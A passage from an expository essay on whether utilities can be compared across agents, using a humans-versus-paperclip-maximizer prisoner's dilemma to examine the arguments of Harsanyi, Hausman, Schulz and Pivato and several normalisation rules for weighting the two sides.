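One objection to step 1 is that we also learn about people from their faces, voices, heartbeats and brain activity. List argues that even if we could measure such signals perfectly for everyone, we would still need to assume that the same signal goes with the same utility in different people. A sceptic could multiply one person's utilities by ten and add that this person shows only a tenth as much for each unit, and the evidence would fit equally well. Harsanyi replied in 1955 that if two people are alike in every way we can observe, a hidden difference between them is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". The sceptic may answer that science gives no reason to assume a hidden similarity either. Harsanyi seems to have the stronger argument for human beings,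 since we normally prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence. But his reply doesn't help us compare our utilities with the maximizer's, because the maximizer isn't like us in the ways we can observe.

Step 4 treats two claims as one. There might be a fact about how utilities compare that we can never discover, and even if there is no such fact, we may still be able to compare utilities reasonably. List defends the second possibility with an analogy to translation. In an example by the philosopher W. V. Quine, speakers of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and with suitable changes elsewhere in the dictionary, both translations fit everything the speakers do. Quine concluded that no fact makes one of them correct. But people still translate, and they have good reasons to choose the simpler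 dictionary.

In the same way, List suggests, we could adopt the simplest account of people's utilities that fits the evidence. Or we could decide on moral grounds that severe deprivation is equally bad for everyone, and that having all one needs is equally good. Either decision goes beyond the evidence without being arbitrary. Robbins might not have objected strongly. He thought societies that didn't assume people were equally capable of satisfaction were unstable, and he was willing to assume it himself for convenience, but he felt "indignation" at being told that it was a scientific fact.

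The comparison can be approximate. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) cites Amartya Sen's question of whether Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. We can answer no without a precise exchange rate between Nero's happiness and other people's. A rough rate might be enough for the paperclip game too, because mutual cooperation has the highest total whenever a paperclip is worth between half a billion and two billion lives. But we are confident about Nero because we have a fair idea of how much a human being can enjoy watching a fire, and we have no similar knowledge of the paperclip maximizer.

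So the sceptical argument establishes that choices alone don't provide a common unit. It leaves open whether something else can provide one.

### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi argued that we can compare utilities by imagining ourselves in other people's positions. If everyone had the same tastes, you could work out how well off somebody else would be with certain resources by asking how well off you would be with the same resources. Tastes differ, but Harsanyi thought that the differences come from people's genes, education and experience, through psychological laws that should be the same for everyone.

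He therefore writes a person's utility as *V*(*A*, *R*), where *A* is the resources available to the person and *R* is the personal characteristics that explain their tastes. *V* represents the psychological laws, so it is the same for everyone. It ranks being one person in one situation against being another person in another, and economists call such rankings *extended preferences*. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler 2014) describes the method as a spectator putting herself "in the shoes" of different people. If the spectator is also impartial, her ranking of their lives can guide moral choices.

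Harsanyi admits that we know very little about *V* and will often make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures. But he argues that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He also accepts that if some very esoteric abstract art did nothing for him, he might never be able to tell whether its admirers really enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves.

But two spectators might disagree. Narens and Skyrms (2017) note in *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others* that Harsanyi simply assumes everybody would agree at some deep enough level, and they call this assumption debatable "to say the least".

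Daniel Hausman makes a more basic objection in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995). Laws about what causes people's preferences don't tell us how well satisfied those preferences are compared with somebody else's. For example, if we had the maximizer's complete design, we would know exactly why it wants paperclips and what it would do to get them, but we still wouldn't know whether two paperclips satisfy it more than saving two billion people satisfies the humans.

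Hausman also argues that asking which life a spectator would prefer does not help us compare how well off people are. She might prefer a life because it is nobler, even though the person living it is worse off. If she prefers it because she thinks that person is better off, she has already made the comparison that her preference was supposed to provide. Greaves and Lederman (2018) find extended preferences less mysterious than other critics do, but doubt that they can save the view that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. They argue that the resulting theory would conflict with that view, yield too few comparisons or have other implausible commitments.

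A spectator who tried to imagine being the maximizer could either compare its experiences or adopt its goal. If she compared its experiences in the four outcomes, she would find none, so three paperclips would be no better than zero. If she adopted its goal, she would rank three paperclips above two but would still have no way to compare that difference to human lives.

Binmore also starts from the idea of imagining oneself as someone else. An *empathetic* preference, in his terms, is a preference for being one person in one situation over being another person in another. It differs from sympathy, the desire for the other person to do well, which the number *k* represented in the paperclip game. A salesman may understand perfectly what it is like to be his customer without wishing the customer any good. But on Binmore's view, as Narens and Skyrms describe it, a society's comparisons rest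 on evolved conventions rather than universal psychological laws, and people can renegotiate their social contract as if they didn't know who they would be under it. Humans and the maximizer have no common society in which such conventions could have evolved.

### Pleasure and satisfied preferences

If utility were simply felt pleasure, spectators would have less to disagree about, because comparing two people's utilities would be a question for psychology and neuroscience. Schulz thinks there is some reason to believe that science can increasingly answer that question. Ng (1997) argues that economists were right to prefer more objective concepts, such as choice, where those are enough, but that they took this too far and so could not deal with many important problems.

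This account gives a definite answer about the maximizer, which gains nothing whether it ends up with one paperclip or three, because it gets no pleasure from them. The account's weakness is that people care about more than pleasure, as the example of confronting a racist shows. Someone who thinks welfare includes getting what one wants, whether or not it feels pleasant, will want to compare satisfied preferences.

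Hausman argues that this comparison is inadequate for moral purposes. Suppose we know only how two people, Ira and Jill, each rank all the possibilities they can conceive of. We might call Jill better satisfied if she is higher in her ranking than Ira is in his. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart the possibilities are. We could count the possibilities above and below each person's position, but the count would depend on how finely we divided the possibilities. If we included gambles, there would be infinitely many both above and below any middling outcome. The count would also depend on what Ira and Jill happened to be able to imagine, which seems morally irrelevant. We can say only whether each of them is at the top, at the bottom or somewhere in between.

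Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities represent how far apart a person's options are, as well as their order, but Hausman thinks they help us compare people only if each person's scale has a top and a bottom. In that case, he thinks the only correct method is to set everyone's bottom at 0 and top at 1. He argues that if two people have no preferences satisfied, neither can be less satisfied than the other. But the method has unattractive results. For example, people who can imagine greater bliss count as worse off, because what they have is further from their top. Since morality needs comparisons of welfare, and these comparisons seem wrong, Hausman concludes that welfare isn't the satisfaction of preferences.

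Weintraub's reply to Hausman, also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, rejects his arguments that there is only one correct method of comparison. She adds that if we had to give up every account of welfare that doesn't permit morally acceptable comparisons, we might have to give up other plausible accounts too. Hausman's point about rankings is harder to reject, because a ranking contains only an order.

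Hausman's method may not give an answer for the maximizer. The maximizer wants as many paperclips as possible, and its utility rises by the same amount with each one. If it can conceive of any number of paperclips, its scale has no top. The best and worst of the game's four outcomes can't set the ends of the scale, because Hausman's scale has to cover everything an agent has conceived of, not just the options at hand. If the maximizer could conceive of at most a billion paperclips, its scale would have a top, but three paperclips would take it only three billionths of the way up.

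People compare one another's welfare all the time, but Hausman doesn't count this against his view, because he sees little reason to think they are comparing how well their preferences are satisfied. When you decide which friend should get a ticket to hear Mozart, you probably think about how much each would enjoy the music. Experience in judging enjoyment doesn't help with an agent that doesn't enjoy anything.

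### Common ancestors, common stories

The philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks that people compare utilities by *simulation*: they imagine being in someone else's situation and use their own reaction as a guide. Simulation is reliable only if the other person's mind works in much the same way as their own. Goldman suggests that natural selection may have made humans "hyper-similar". Schulz finds a related idea in Binmore, who writes that evolution has led people to sympathize with their children and, to varying degrees, with their partners, friends and tribe. Schulz thinks this assumes that people are alike enough for sympathy to be accurate.

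He explains the argument by comparing minds to livers. A liver that works badly makes its owner less likely to survive, so natural selection spreads the design that works best. People are also closely related, and the DNA of any two people differs by only about 0.1%, so we should expect human livers to work alike. If minds are similar in this respect, people may want different things but want them on the same scale.

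Schulz doesn't think this is good enough. Most leaves on a sugar maple are between three and six inches across, so one normal leaf can be twice as wide as another. Differences of that size between people's utilities could easily change who gains more. Evolution may also produce several designs that work equally well. Tibetan highlanders, for example, produce haemoglobin differently from other people. And human minds depend heavily on culture, which varies from place to place.

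The appeal to natural selection has a further problem, because selection can favour one trait over another only if the difference affects survival or reproduction. If two people differ only in the way Jevons imagined, they make all the same choices, so selection cannot favour either of them. Common ancestry might still have made them alike, but the comparison with livers is much weaker than it looks.

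Schulz proposes that people learn from their culture how intensely to want things. Stoic lectures teach restraint, while in the Bible Jacob tears his clothes in grief and refuses to be comforted. From such lectures and stories, people can learn where to put zero on their utility scale, for instance by learning whether to expect a life without pain. They can also learn the size of a unit, by learning how much discomfort is worth noticing.

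He illustrates this with a computer model in which ten families settle an area. Each starts with a farming method and a utility scale, both chosen at random from 100 possibilities. The family whose farming is closest to the best method determines the society's founding myth, which includes that family's farming method and utility scale. Better farmers have more children. The children begin with roughly their parents' method and scale, then move towards those in the myth as they grow up. The utility scales have no effect on survival, but they still converge, because people learn them from the same stories as farming. In one run they all ended up between 70 and 80, and in another between 25 and 35.

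Schulz concludes that comparisons are sometimes possible within a culture and harder between cultures. This is plausible, but the model gives it only limited support. The scales converge largely because the model makes children move towards the myth. Schulz also acknowledges that people might learn only how strongly to *express* their feelings. And the model assumes from the start that each person has a utility scale that doesn't show in their choices. It can explain how people might come to have similar scales, but it wouldn't answer a determined sceptic who thinks such scales are meaningless.

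The maximizer shares no ancestors or stories with us, so neither version of the argument gives any reason to expect its scale to resemble ours. Pivato discusses a way to extend comparisons to unfamiliar minds step by step. People can compare their present selves with their past ones, as when someone judges that they enjoy playing the piano more now than they did as a teenager. Perhaps each of us can make accurate comparisons only with fairly similar minds. Pivato shows that, if these local comparisons are consistent, we can join them into a chain that reaches much further. A chain from humans to the maximizer would have to pass through minds that cared less and less about anything except paperclips and had weaker and weaker feelings about paperclips too. If the chain compared feelings, there would be none left to compare by the end. If it compared preferences, it is hard to see what basis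 the last few minds would have for the comparison.

### A rate that two agents settle on

Narens and Skyrms suspect that people who compare utilities are settling on an exchange rate between them rather than discovering one. For example, Adam might offer to wash the dishes because he thinks Eve hates doing it more than he does. If Eve disagrees, they talk about it and adjust. After years together, they agree about who minds each chore more, and they may believe they have found out the truth. But they could have settled on a different exchange rate and been equally satisfied with it.

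Suppose Adam thinks one unit of Eve's utility is worth one of his, and Eve thinks it is worth four. After each disagreement, Adam moves an eighth of the gap towards Eve's rate and Eve moves a quarter of the gap towards his. Each disagreement leaves five-eighths of the gap, so after five, less than a tenth of the original gap remains, and their rates approach 2. Narens and Skyrms prove that the gap shrinks to zero whenever each new gap is smaller than the last and depends continuously on it. With concessions of different sizes, Adam and Eve could have ended up anywhere between 1 and 4.

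With three people, the rates may be inconsistent. Suppose Adam and Eve agree that one unit of Eve's utility is worth two of Adam's, and Adam and Susanne agree that one unit of Adam's is worth two of Susanne's. One unit of Eve's should then be worth four of Susanne's, but Eve and Susanne may have agreed on three. In earlier work, Narens and Duncan Luce proposed looking for such mismatches as evidence that people mistake a convention for a fact. Mismatches wouldn't be conclusive evidence, because people who were measuring something real, but inaccurately, would also produce them.

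A convention doesn't require common ancestors, similar minds or feelings, so this account could in principle include the maximizer. But a convention does require conversation and what Narens and Skyrms call "good will", meaning that each side moves towards the other's rate. Yudkowsky's two sides meet only once, and the maximizer has no good will. The proof also assumes a finite gap between the starting rates. If each side's rate reflected only its own goals, the maximizer would place no value on human gains, and the humans would place none on paperclips. The rate for converting human gains into the maximizer's would then start at zero for one side and infinity for the other.

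A maximizer that expected many more dealings with humans might still agree to a rate, for the same reason it might cooperate in a repeated game. Both sides could then use the rate to settle later disputes. But they would have chosen it as part of a bargain, so neither could use it to argue that the bargain was fair.

### No rate, or a rate of zero

If comparisons of utility depend on similar minds, there may be no exchange rate between the humans' gains and the maximizer's. If they depend on pleasure, the rate is zero, and the maximizer's gains count for nothing. These conclusions have different consequences for the game, although both might seem like reasons to ignore the maximizer.

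| What we know about *w* | What the totals establish |
|---|---|
| There is no such rate | Nothing, because there are no totals |
| It could be any positive number | Mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection |
| It is between one half and 2 | Mutual cooperation is best and mutual defection is worst |
| It is zero | The humans defecting alone is best, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and the maximizer defecting alone |

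If there is no rate for converting one side's utility into the other's, nobody can say that the humans should have all of substance S because the total would be higher, or that cooperation produces the highest total. Robbins's scepticism applies equally to both claims, so it doesn't support the idea that human gains are larger. The Pareto argument still holds, because both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

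Setting the rate at zero requires a positive claim, for example that only feelings matter. Many people would accept that, but others think it matters whether a preference is satisfied even if nobody feels the difference, which is one reason for respecting the wishes of the dead. They could give the maximizer's preferences some weight, but they would then have to say how much.

Someone can also accept the sceptical argument about the strength of the maximizer's preferences and still give them no moral weight. That zero weight would be a moral judgement rather than a measurement, so learning more about the preferences wouldn't change it. Someone who gives paperclips some weight but doesn't know how much can say only that mutual cooperation has a higher total than mutual defection. To say more, they would need a rule for choosing the rate.

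## Ways to put two utility functions on one scale

Philosophers disagree about whether different agents' utilities are comparable, but an arbitrator in the paperclip game still has to choose between the outcomes. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if an arbitrator's preferences meet a few modest conditions, the arbitrator will choose as if adding up the two sides' utilities at a fixed exchange rate. The proof doesn't determine the rate, so people have proposed rules for choosing one. For the game as Yudkowsky wrote it, the most popular rules give a rate of 1, which favours mutual cooperation. But small changes to the set of possible outcomes can lead to very different rates.

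### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Suppose the arbitrator can choose any outcome of the game or any lottery between outcomes. The theorem has three premises:

1. Each side's preferences between lotteries meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, so each side has a utility function.
2. The arbitrator's preferences between the same lotteries meet those conditions too.
3. If both sides like one lottery at least as much as another, so does the arbitrator. If one of them also prefers it, the arbitrator prefers it.

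*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls the first half of premise 3 "Ex-Ante Pareto", because it applies before anybody knows how the lottery will turn out. From these premises it follows that the arbitrator ranks lotteries by the expected value of

*a* × (humans' utility) + *b* × (maximizer's utility),

where *a* and *b* are positive numbers.

The proof starts with premise 3, which makes the arbitrator indifferent between two lotteries whenever each side is. The arbitrator's utility therefore depends only on the two sides' expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each side's expected utility is halfway between its expected utilities for the two, and by premise 2 so is the arbitrator's. Other odds give the corresponding weighted average. The only functions that treat every mixture this way are weighted sums, apart from a constant that affects no choices.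 The weights are positive because the arbitrator must favour anything that helps one side without hurting the other.

If we measure the humans' utility in billions of lives and the maximizer's in paperclips, *b* divided by *a* is the exchange rate *w*. The three premises require only that *w* is above zero, so an arbitrator could value a paperclip at a billion lives or at a millionth of a life and still satisfy them.

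Each arbitrator does have a definite rate, provided the two sides' preferences are independent enough. According to *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018), this means that for each side there must be two lotteries between which only that side has a preference. Suppose the humans seize alone with probability two-thirds and the maximizer seizes alone otherwise. On average, this lottery gives the maximizer one paperclip, the same as mutual defection, but saves two billion people instead of one billion, so only the humans would have a preference between the lottery and mutual defection. With the odds reversed, only the maximizer would. We could therefore work out any arbitrator's rate from its choices, but another arbitrator could have a different rate and be just as consistent.

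Amartya Sen objected that the weights depend on how we write the utility functions. If we multiply the maximizer's utilities by a thousand, the same arbitrator must give them a weight a thousand times smaller. So nobody can follow the instruction "give both sides equal weight" until we choose a scale for each utility function. *w* seems to describe the arbitrator's values rather than a fact about the two players, so a sceptic about comparing utilities can accept the whole theorem. The theorem still matters, because an arbitrator who refuses to trade lives for paperclips at any rate has to reject one of its premises.

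The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, such as countries, that build a machine to act for both of them. If no other plan for the machine would be better for both, the plan maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. Critch shows that the weights then shift towards the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observes. Suppose the machine will hand out four units of substance S after a coin toss. The humans are 90% sure that the coin will land heads, and the maximizer is 90% sure that it will land tails. They could agree that the humans get everything on heads and the maximizer everything on tails. Each side then expects 3.6 units, compared with two from an even split. To keep to this agreement, the machine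 has to give the humans nine times as much weight as the maximizer after heads, and the reverse after tails. If the weights were fixed, it would have no reason to divide the units differently after heads than after tails.

### Zero to one

Most rules for fixing the rate rewrite each side's utilities in the form

(*u* − *c*) / *m*,

where *c* sets the zero and *m* measures how widely the side's utilities vary. Subtracting *c* doesn't affect which outcome has the highest total, so only *m* matters. If the humans care only about the average number of lives saved, the rate is

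*w* = *m* for the humans / *m* for the maximizer.

The simplest choice for *m* is the difference in utility between a side's best and worst outcomes, so that each side's utilities run from 0 to 1. This is *range normalisation*, or the zero-one rule, which Daniel Hausman thought was the only correct way to compare how well satisfied people's preferences are. The game's four outcomes span three billion lives for the humans and three paperclips for the maximizer, so *w* is 1. Mutual cooperation then totals 1.33, a lone seizure by either side totals 1, and mutual defection totals 0.67. If the humans are cautious, with utilities equal to the square root of the number of lives saved, the total for mutual cooperation rises to 1.48.

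This result is less impressive than it looks because Yudkowsky gave both players the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. For humans who care only about averages, any rule that uses only those numbers and treats the players alike must set *w* at 1. Shilov and colleagues call this equal treatment "anonymity" and list it as an optional property of a measure of social welfare. Equal treatment is reasonable to want from an arbitrator, but it isn't evidence that two paperclips satisfy the maximizer as much as two billion lives satisfy the humans.

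The players also have preferences about outcomes other than the game's four. We could instead set each side's scale by its best and worst possible outcomes. The human scale might run from nobody alive to eight billion people alive. If *M* is the largest possible number of paperclips, *w* is then 8/*M*.

| Most paperclips possible (*M*) | Value of one paperclip | Outcome with the highest total |
|---|---|---|
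| 3 | 2.67 billion lives | Only the maximizer defects |
| 10 | 0.8 billion lives | Both cooperate |
| 1 trillion | 0.008 of a life | Only the humans defect |

When *M* is 3, the maximizer gets all the paperclips it can and all four billion people with the disease die. When *M* is a trillion, the humans save three billion people and the maximizer gets nothing. Mutual cooperation has the highest total only if *M* is between 4 and 16. But each player's preferences about the game's four outcomes, and about every gamble between them, are the same in all three rows.

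### Which outcomes should count?

The zero-one rule doesn't work if the maximizer's utility has no upper bound, and *w* falls towards zero as *M* grows without limit. The amount of matter in any universe may be finite, which would limit the number of paperclips. The rule would then work, but the value of the maximizer's two paperclips would depend on the size of its universe.

The same rules can help a person who is unsure which moral theory is right give each theory a fair share of influence, but uncertainty about the size of the universe causes a problem. A commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, a blog post about this use, imagined someone who fixes the scales before knowing how big the universe is. This person would put nearly all their effort into total utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, if the universe turned out to be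 bigger than expected, and almost none if it turned out to be smaller. The post's author suggested using a separate scale for each possible size, but noticed that total utilitarianism would then have less weight in large universes than in small ones.

A strong desire about something nobody can change causes a similar problem. Suppose Carol and Dan both want a concert ticket, and Dan wants nothing else. Carol also wants the number of stars in the Milky Way to be odd, and cares about that 99 times as much as the ticket. On a scale from 0 to 1 that covers all possible outcomes, the ticket is worth 0.01 to Carol and 1 to Dan. The zero-one rule would therefore treat Dan as wanting the ticket a hundred times as much as Carol does, although they would make the same choices about tickets.

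Carol's utilities show only that she wants the ticket much less than she wants an odd number of stars, not that she wants it less than Dan does. She may care less about it than he does, like a person too worried about something else to enjoy an ice cream. But she might also want the ticket just as much as Dan does and have an enormous extra wish as well.

A better reply is to count only the outcomes that the decision can affect. The number of stars is the same whoever gets the ticket, so it doesn't count, and Carol and Dan have an equal claim. In the paperclip game, we again get the four outcomes and a rate of 1. Another proposal is to match people's scales on a set of familiar outcomes, such as ordinary meals and illnesses. That might work quite well for humans, but the maximizer has no such outcomes in common with us.

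Counting only available outcomes still gives strange results when one of them is very bad. Suppose an accident could kill the four billion people who don't have the disease and leave no paperclips. The humans' scale now runs from losing four billion lives to saving three billion, a range of seven billion, while the maximizer's still covers three paperclips. That raises *w* to 2.33, and the outcome in which the maximizer seizes alone now has the highest total. Neither side wants the accident and no arbitrator would choose it, but adding it to the list means that two billion fewer people are saved. This breaks one of Kenneth Arrow's conditions, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which says that the choice between two outcomes shouldn't depend on whether a third is available.

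Under the zero-one rule, the more the humans have to fear, the less each life counts and the worse they do. That is odd even if, as a defender of the rule could say, the accident is relevant because it shows how much the humans have at stake.

### Spread instead of extremes

*Variance normalisation* makes *m* the standard deviation of a side's utilities, which reflects all the outcomes instead of only the best and worst. If outcome *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and utility *u*ᵢ, then

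*m* = √(Σ *p*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − average)²).

Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for this rule in 2013, and Will MacAskill argued for it in 2014 as a way to make choices under moral uncertainty. If the game's four outcomes are equally likely, *m* is about 1.12 for each side, so *w* is again 1.

The rule's result depends on the probabilities chosen. Suppose the humans are equally likely to cooperate or defect, but the maximizer defects with 90% probability. The standard deviation is then about 0.78 for lives and 1.04 for paperclips, so *w* falls to 0.75. Mutual cooperation still has the highest total, but it's hard to see why a paperclip should be worth less because the maximizer is likely to defect.

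Unlikely extremes matter less under this rule than under the zero-one rule, but they can still dominate. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the maximizer will end up with a trillion paperclips whatever the two sides do, this alone raises the standard deviation for paperclips to about a billion. If lives saved vary as they do when the four outcomes are equally likely, a paperclip then counts for about as much as one human life, and the rule favors the outcome that saves the most lives.

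Another rule, *mean-max*, measures from the average outcome to the best one. Its result depends on how we list the outcomes, as does the result of using variance if all outcomes get the same probability. In the paperclip game, each side's average is 1.5 and its best is 3, so *w* is 1. Suppose there are four slightly different ways for the humans to seize alone, all with the same result, and we list them separately. The humans' average rises to about 2.14, because more of the listed outcomes are good for them, and the maximizer's falls to about 0.86. The humans' *m* is now 0.86 and the maximizer's is 2.14, so *w* is 0.4, and the highest total comes from letting the humans seize alone.

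### What each side would do if it were in charge

Both the accident and the repeated outcomes cause trouble because they affect the scales even though no one would choose the accident and the repetitions add nothing new. We can avoid this by measuring from some natural starting point to the best outcome a side could get if it made the decision. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, uses

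(*u* − *q*) / (*B* − *q*),

where *q* is the side's utility in the status quo and *B* is what Pivato calls its "dictatorship" utility. This dictator has limited powers, because nobody may end up worse off than in the status quo.

Suppose the status quo is mutual defection, which gives each side 1. Without making the maximizer worse off, the humans do best by tossing a coin between seizing alone and mutual cooperation. On average, this saves 2.5 billion people and leaves the maximizer with one paperclip. By the same reasoning, the maximizer's best is an average of 2.5 paperclips, so *B* − *q* is 1.5 for both sides and *w* is 1. The possible accident doesn't affect this calculation, and neither do paperclips that no agreement could produce.

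Pivato admits that the rule works by "effectively legislating" that every side's status quo is morally equivalent, and likewise every side's dictatorship. In one of his two arguments for the rule, an arbitrator compares methods for settling disputes. She prefers any method that is better for everybody, treats random mixtures of methods consistently, and doesn't mind which party gets to be dictator. Pivato proves that she would not prefer any method to adding up utilities on these scales.

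The proof relies mainly on the last condition. Because Pivato lets the chance of using each method vary from one dispute to another, the arbitrator has to be indifferent to who is dictator in any particular dispute, no matter how much more one party seems to have at stake. In the paperclip game, she would have to think it just as good to give the maximizer an extra one and a half paperclips as to save another one and a half billion people. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's indignation will disagree, and the proof gives them no reason to reconsider.

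In Pivato's other argument, people choose a method for a long series of future disputes without knowing which role they will have in each. If the disputes come from a suitable random process, each person expects to do better under the zero-to-one scales than under any other method whose results don't depend on the units of utility. This argument is more persuasive for people who might really swap roles. A human who imagined having the maximizer's role half the time would first have to decide how much to care about paperclips while in that role.

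*Best utility normalisation method to date?* proposes starting instead from a *random dictator*, where each agent has an equal chance of making the whole decision. Then *m* is the difference between what an agent gets by deciding for itself and what it can expect from the random dictator. In the paperclip game, the humans would save three billion people by deciding for themselves and can expect to save 1.5 billion under a random dictator. The maximizer's figures are three paperclips and 1.5, so *w* is again 1. The accident has no effect because no dictator would choose it, and listing an outcome more than once doesn't matter either.

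One weakness, according to the post, is that the rule favours large groups twice. Suppose nine agents want to save lives and a tenth wants paperclips. A random dictator would save an average of 2.7 billion people and make 0.3 paperclips, so *m* is 0.3 for each of the nine and 2.7 for the tenth. Each of the nine therefore gets nine times as much weight as the tenth, and together they get 81 times as much. A commenter pointed out that agents could cheat by pretending to favour an outcome that was especially bad for the others, which would increase the others' *m* and so reduce their weight.

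These rules are easier to defend as ways of sharing influence than as measurements of satisfaction. It may be fair to let each party move the decision equally far from some starting point, just as it may be fair to give each voter one vote, but neither rule shows that everyone involved cares equally about the result.

### Saying what you want

The arbitrator has to find out what each side wants, and either side may gain by lying. Under the zero-one rule over all possible outcomes, a maximizer that could have had as many as ten paperclips does better by claiming that it could never have more than three. This lie raises *w* from 0.8 to 2.67 and gives the maximizer the right to seize alone. The humans could likewise try understating how many lives could ever be at stake.

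Even if the set of outcomes is fixed, people may exaggerate. When there are many options and the vote could be close, a voter often does best by giving 1 to every option above some level and 0 to the rest. The zero-one rule then becomes *approval voting*, in which people mark the options they find acceptable. This loses the information about strength of preference that the scales were meant to capture, though some people think approval voting is a perfectly good way to vote.

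Variance normalisation seems to discourage exaggeration, because extreme reports increase the standard deviation, which shrinks all the utilities the agent reports. Suppose the humans claim to care only about seizing alone, giving it 1 and the other outcomes 0, while the maximizer reports honestly. If all outcomes are equally likely, the total is 2.31 when the humans seize alone and 2.68 when the maximizer does, so by exaggerating, the humans lose every life they could have saved.

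Under the rule, an agent that knows what the other side will report can still gain by lying, even if everyone agrees about the probabilities. For example, if the humans report 10 for seizing alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, their lone seizure wins with 2.72, ahead of the maximizer's lone seizure at 2.68 and mutual cooperation at 2.61. Supporters of the rule have claimed that it removes the incentive to lie when the probabilities are agreed, which might still be true for agents that can only guess at each other's reports.

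### Paying in something both sides want

Many of these rules can also be interpreted in terms of what an agent would pay to control a decision. According to the blog post *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, the zero-one rule divides each agent's utilities by the most it would pay to take over a decision from a nemesis who wants the exact opposite. Mean-max instead uses the most the agent would pay to replace a random choice with its own. Variance normalisation doesn't seem to fit this pattern.

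When one reader asked what it means to "pay utility", another answered that it means accepting a loss outside the game to get a better result inside it. But if each side's loss matters only to itself, we still don't have a common unit. The humans would give up the equivalent of three billion lives and the maximizer would give up the equivalent of three paperclips, and we would have to decide whether those losses were equal.

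If two agents can transfer a good that both value, they can use it as a common scale. Suppose an agent's utility is *v* + λ*t*, where *v* is the value of the outcome to the agent, *t* is the amount of the good it receives, and λ is how much it values each unit. Then *v*/λ is the value of the outcome measured in units of the good. Rescaling the agent's utility multiplies *v* and λ by the same factor, so *v*/λ stays the same. Such preferences, which economists call *quasilinear*, require every extra unit of the good to be worth the same to the agent, whatever the outcome and however much the agent already has.

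*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives an example in which Alice and Bob divide a pile of tokens. Say there are 100, and Alice can exchange each for a cent while Bob can exchange each for $10 million. On a scale from 0 to 1, a token is worth 0.01 to each of them, so every division has the same total and the zero-one rule doesn't favor any of them. If they split the tokens equally, Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. But both would rather let Bob take all the tokens and pay Alice out of the extra $500 million. Since they can pay each other, the tokens are in a clear sense worth a billion times more to Bob.

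Payments also make lying expensive. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so your best bid is what the item is worth to you. Bidding more changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between that value and your bid, and then you win but pay too much. Bidding less doesn't lower the price if you win, and it can lose you an item you would have bought for less than it is worth to you.

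A commenter on the post still insisted that utility is "private and incomparable." The author replied that the method measures how much people would pay to move to a better outcome, which has an objective answer. Both are right, because willingness to pay compares values in money, not satisfaction. A rich person may pay more for a coat than a freezing person can afford. The author acknowledges that bids reveal preferences only when everybody has enough money. Markets often ignore the difference between money and satisfaction. For example, *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) notes that wholesale energy markets tend to treat a unit of energy as comparable across participants because it has an economic value.

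Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, extend the idea beyond physical goods. Their common unit is a "virtual commodity", a systematic way of changing outcomes by an amount *t*. Changing an outcome by 2 and then by 3 must be the same as changing it by 5. They count the utilities as comparable if a change of *t* always raises every agent's utility by *t*.

Such a unit is easy to find for the paperclip game if we allow fractions of a paperclip. Let one unit be a billion lives plus one paperclip. Adding a unit raises both the humans' utility and the maximizer's by 1, so *w* is 1. But the unit could equally be a billion lives plus ten paperclips. For this to raise the maximizer's utility by 1, each paperclip must count for a tenth, so *w* is 0.1. Every positive rate corresponds to some bundle of this kind.

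Caradonna and Raines accept that several units may be possible and that choosing between them takes further economic or moral considerations. They don't claim that their utilities measure happiness. Their main result about gambles is that Harsanyi's weighted sums, the zero-one rule and Nash welfare, which multiplies the parties' gains, all amount to adding comparable utilities in different units. When the agents' preferences are varied enough, these three and simple combinations of them are the only possibilities. This narrows the choice of formula a good deal but doesn't determine the exchange rate between paperclips and lives.

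### Two universes and no currency

The humans and the maximizer do both want substance S. If each unit can save a billion people or make one paperclip, as the numbers in the table suggest, S could serve as their currency. Humans who care only about averages would value a billion lives at one unit of S, and the maximizer would value a paperclip the same, so *w* would be 1. Mutual cooperation would then have the highest total because it preserves all four units. But this exchange rate depends on technology. If the maximizer learned to make two paperclips from each unit, a paperclip would be worth only half a billion lives, though the maximizer's goal would not have changed.

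Two sides can also measure their payoffs in S without being able to transfer S to each other. If they could make binding agreements to transfer it, the humans could promise the maximizer some of their S in return for not seizing. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, each side gets its only chance to seize just before the connection between the universes collapses, so neither can transfer S afterwards, and nobody can enforce a promise made beforehand.

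No other good would help, because the maximizer has no use for money or for paperclips in our universe, and the humans will soon be unable to reach the maximizer's universe. In a later discussion of the post, *Seq Rerun The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, one reader suggested that the survivors would need paperclips, so saving them would be good for the maximizer too, but those paperclips would be in the wrong universe. If the two sides had shared a universe and had a reliable way to make payments, the humans might have bought the maximizer's share of S with ordinary paperclips. Almost any rate would have made both sides better off, and the rate would have been a price that nobody needed to treat as a comparison of utilities.

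### Agents whose welfare is unknown

Yudkowsky stipulates that the maximizer has no welfare, but people may not know whether a real artificial agent has any. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study situations in which several people each delegate their decisions to a machine. The machines then interact, as self-driving cars do when they choose routes on the same roads. The paper measures how well the machines cooperate by adding up their utilities, which seems to assume that the machines have comparable welfare.

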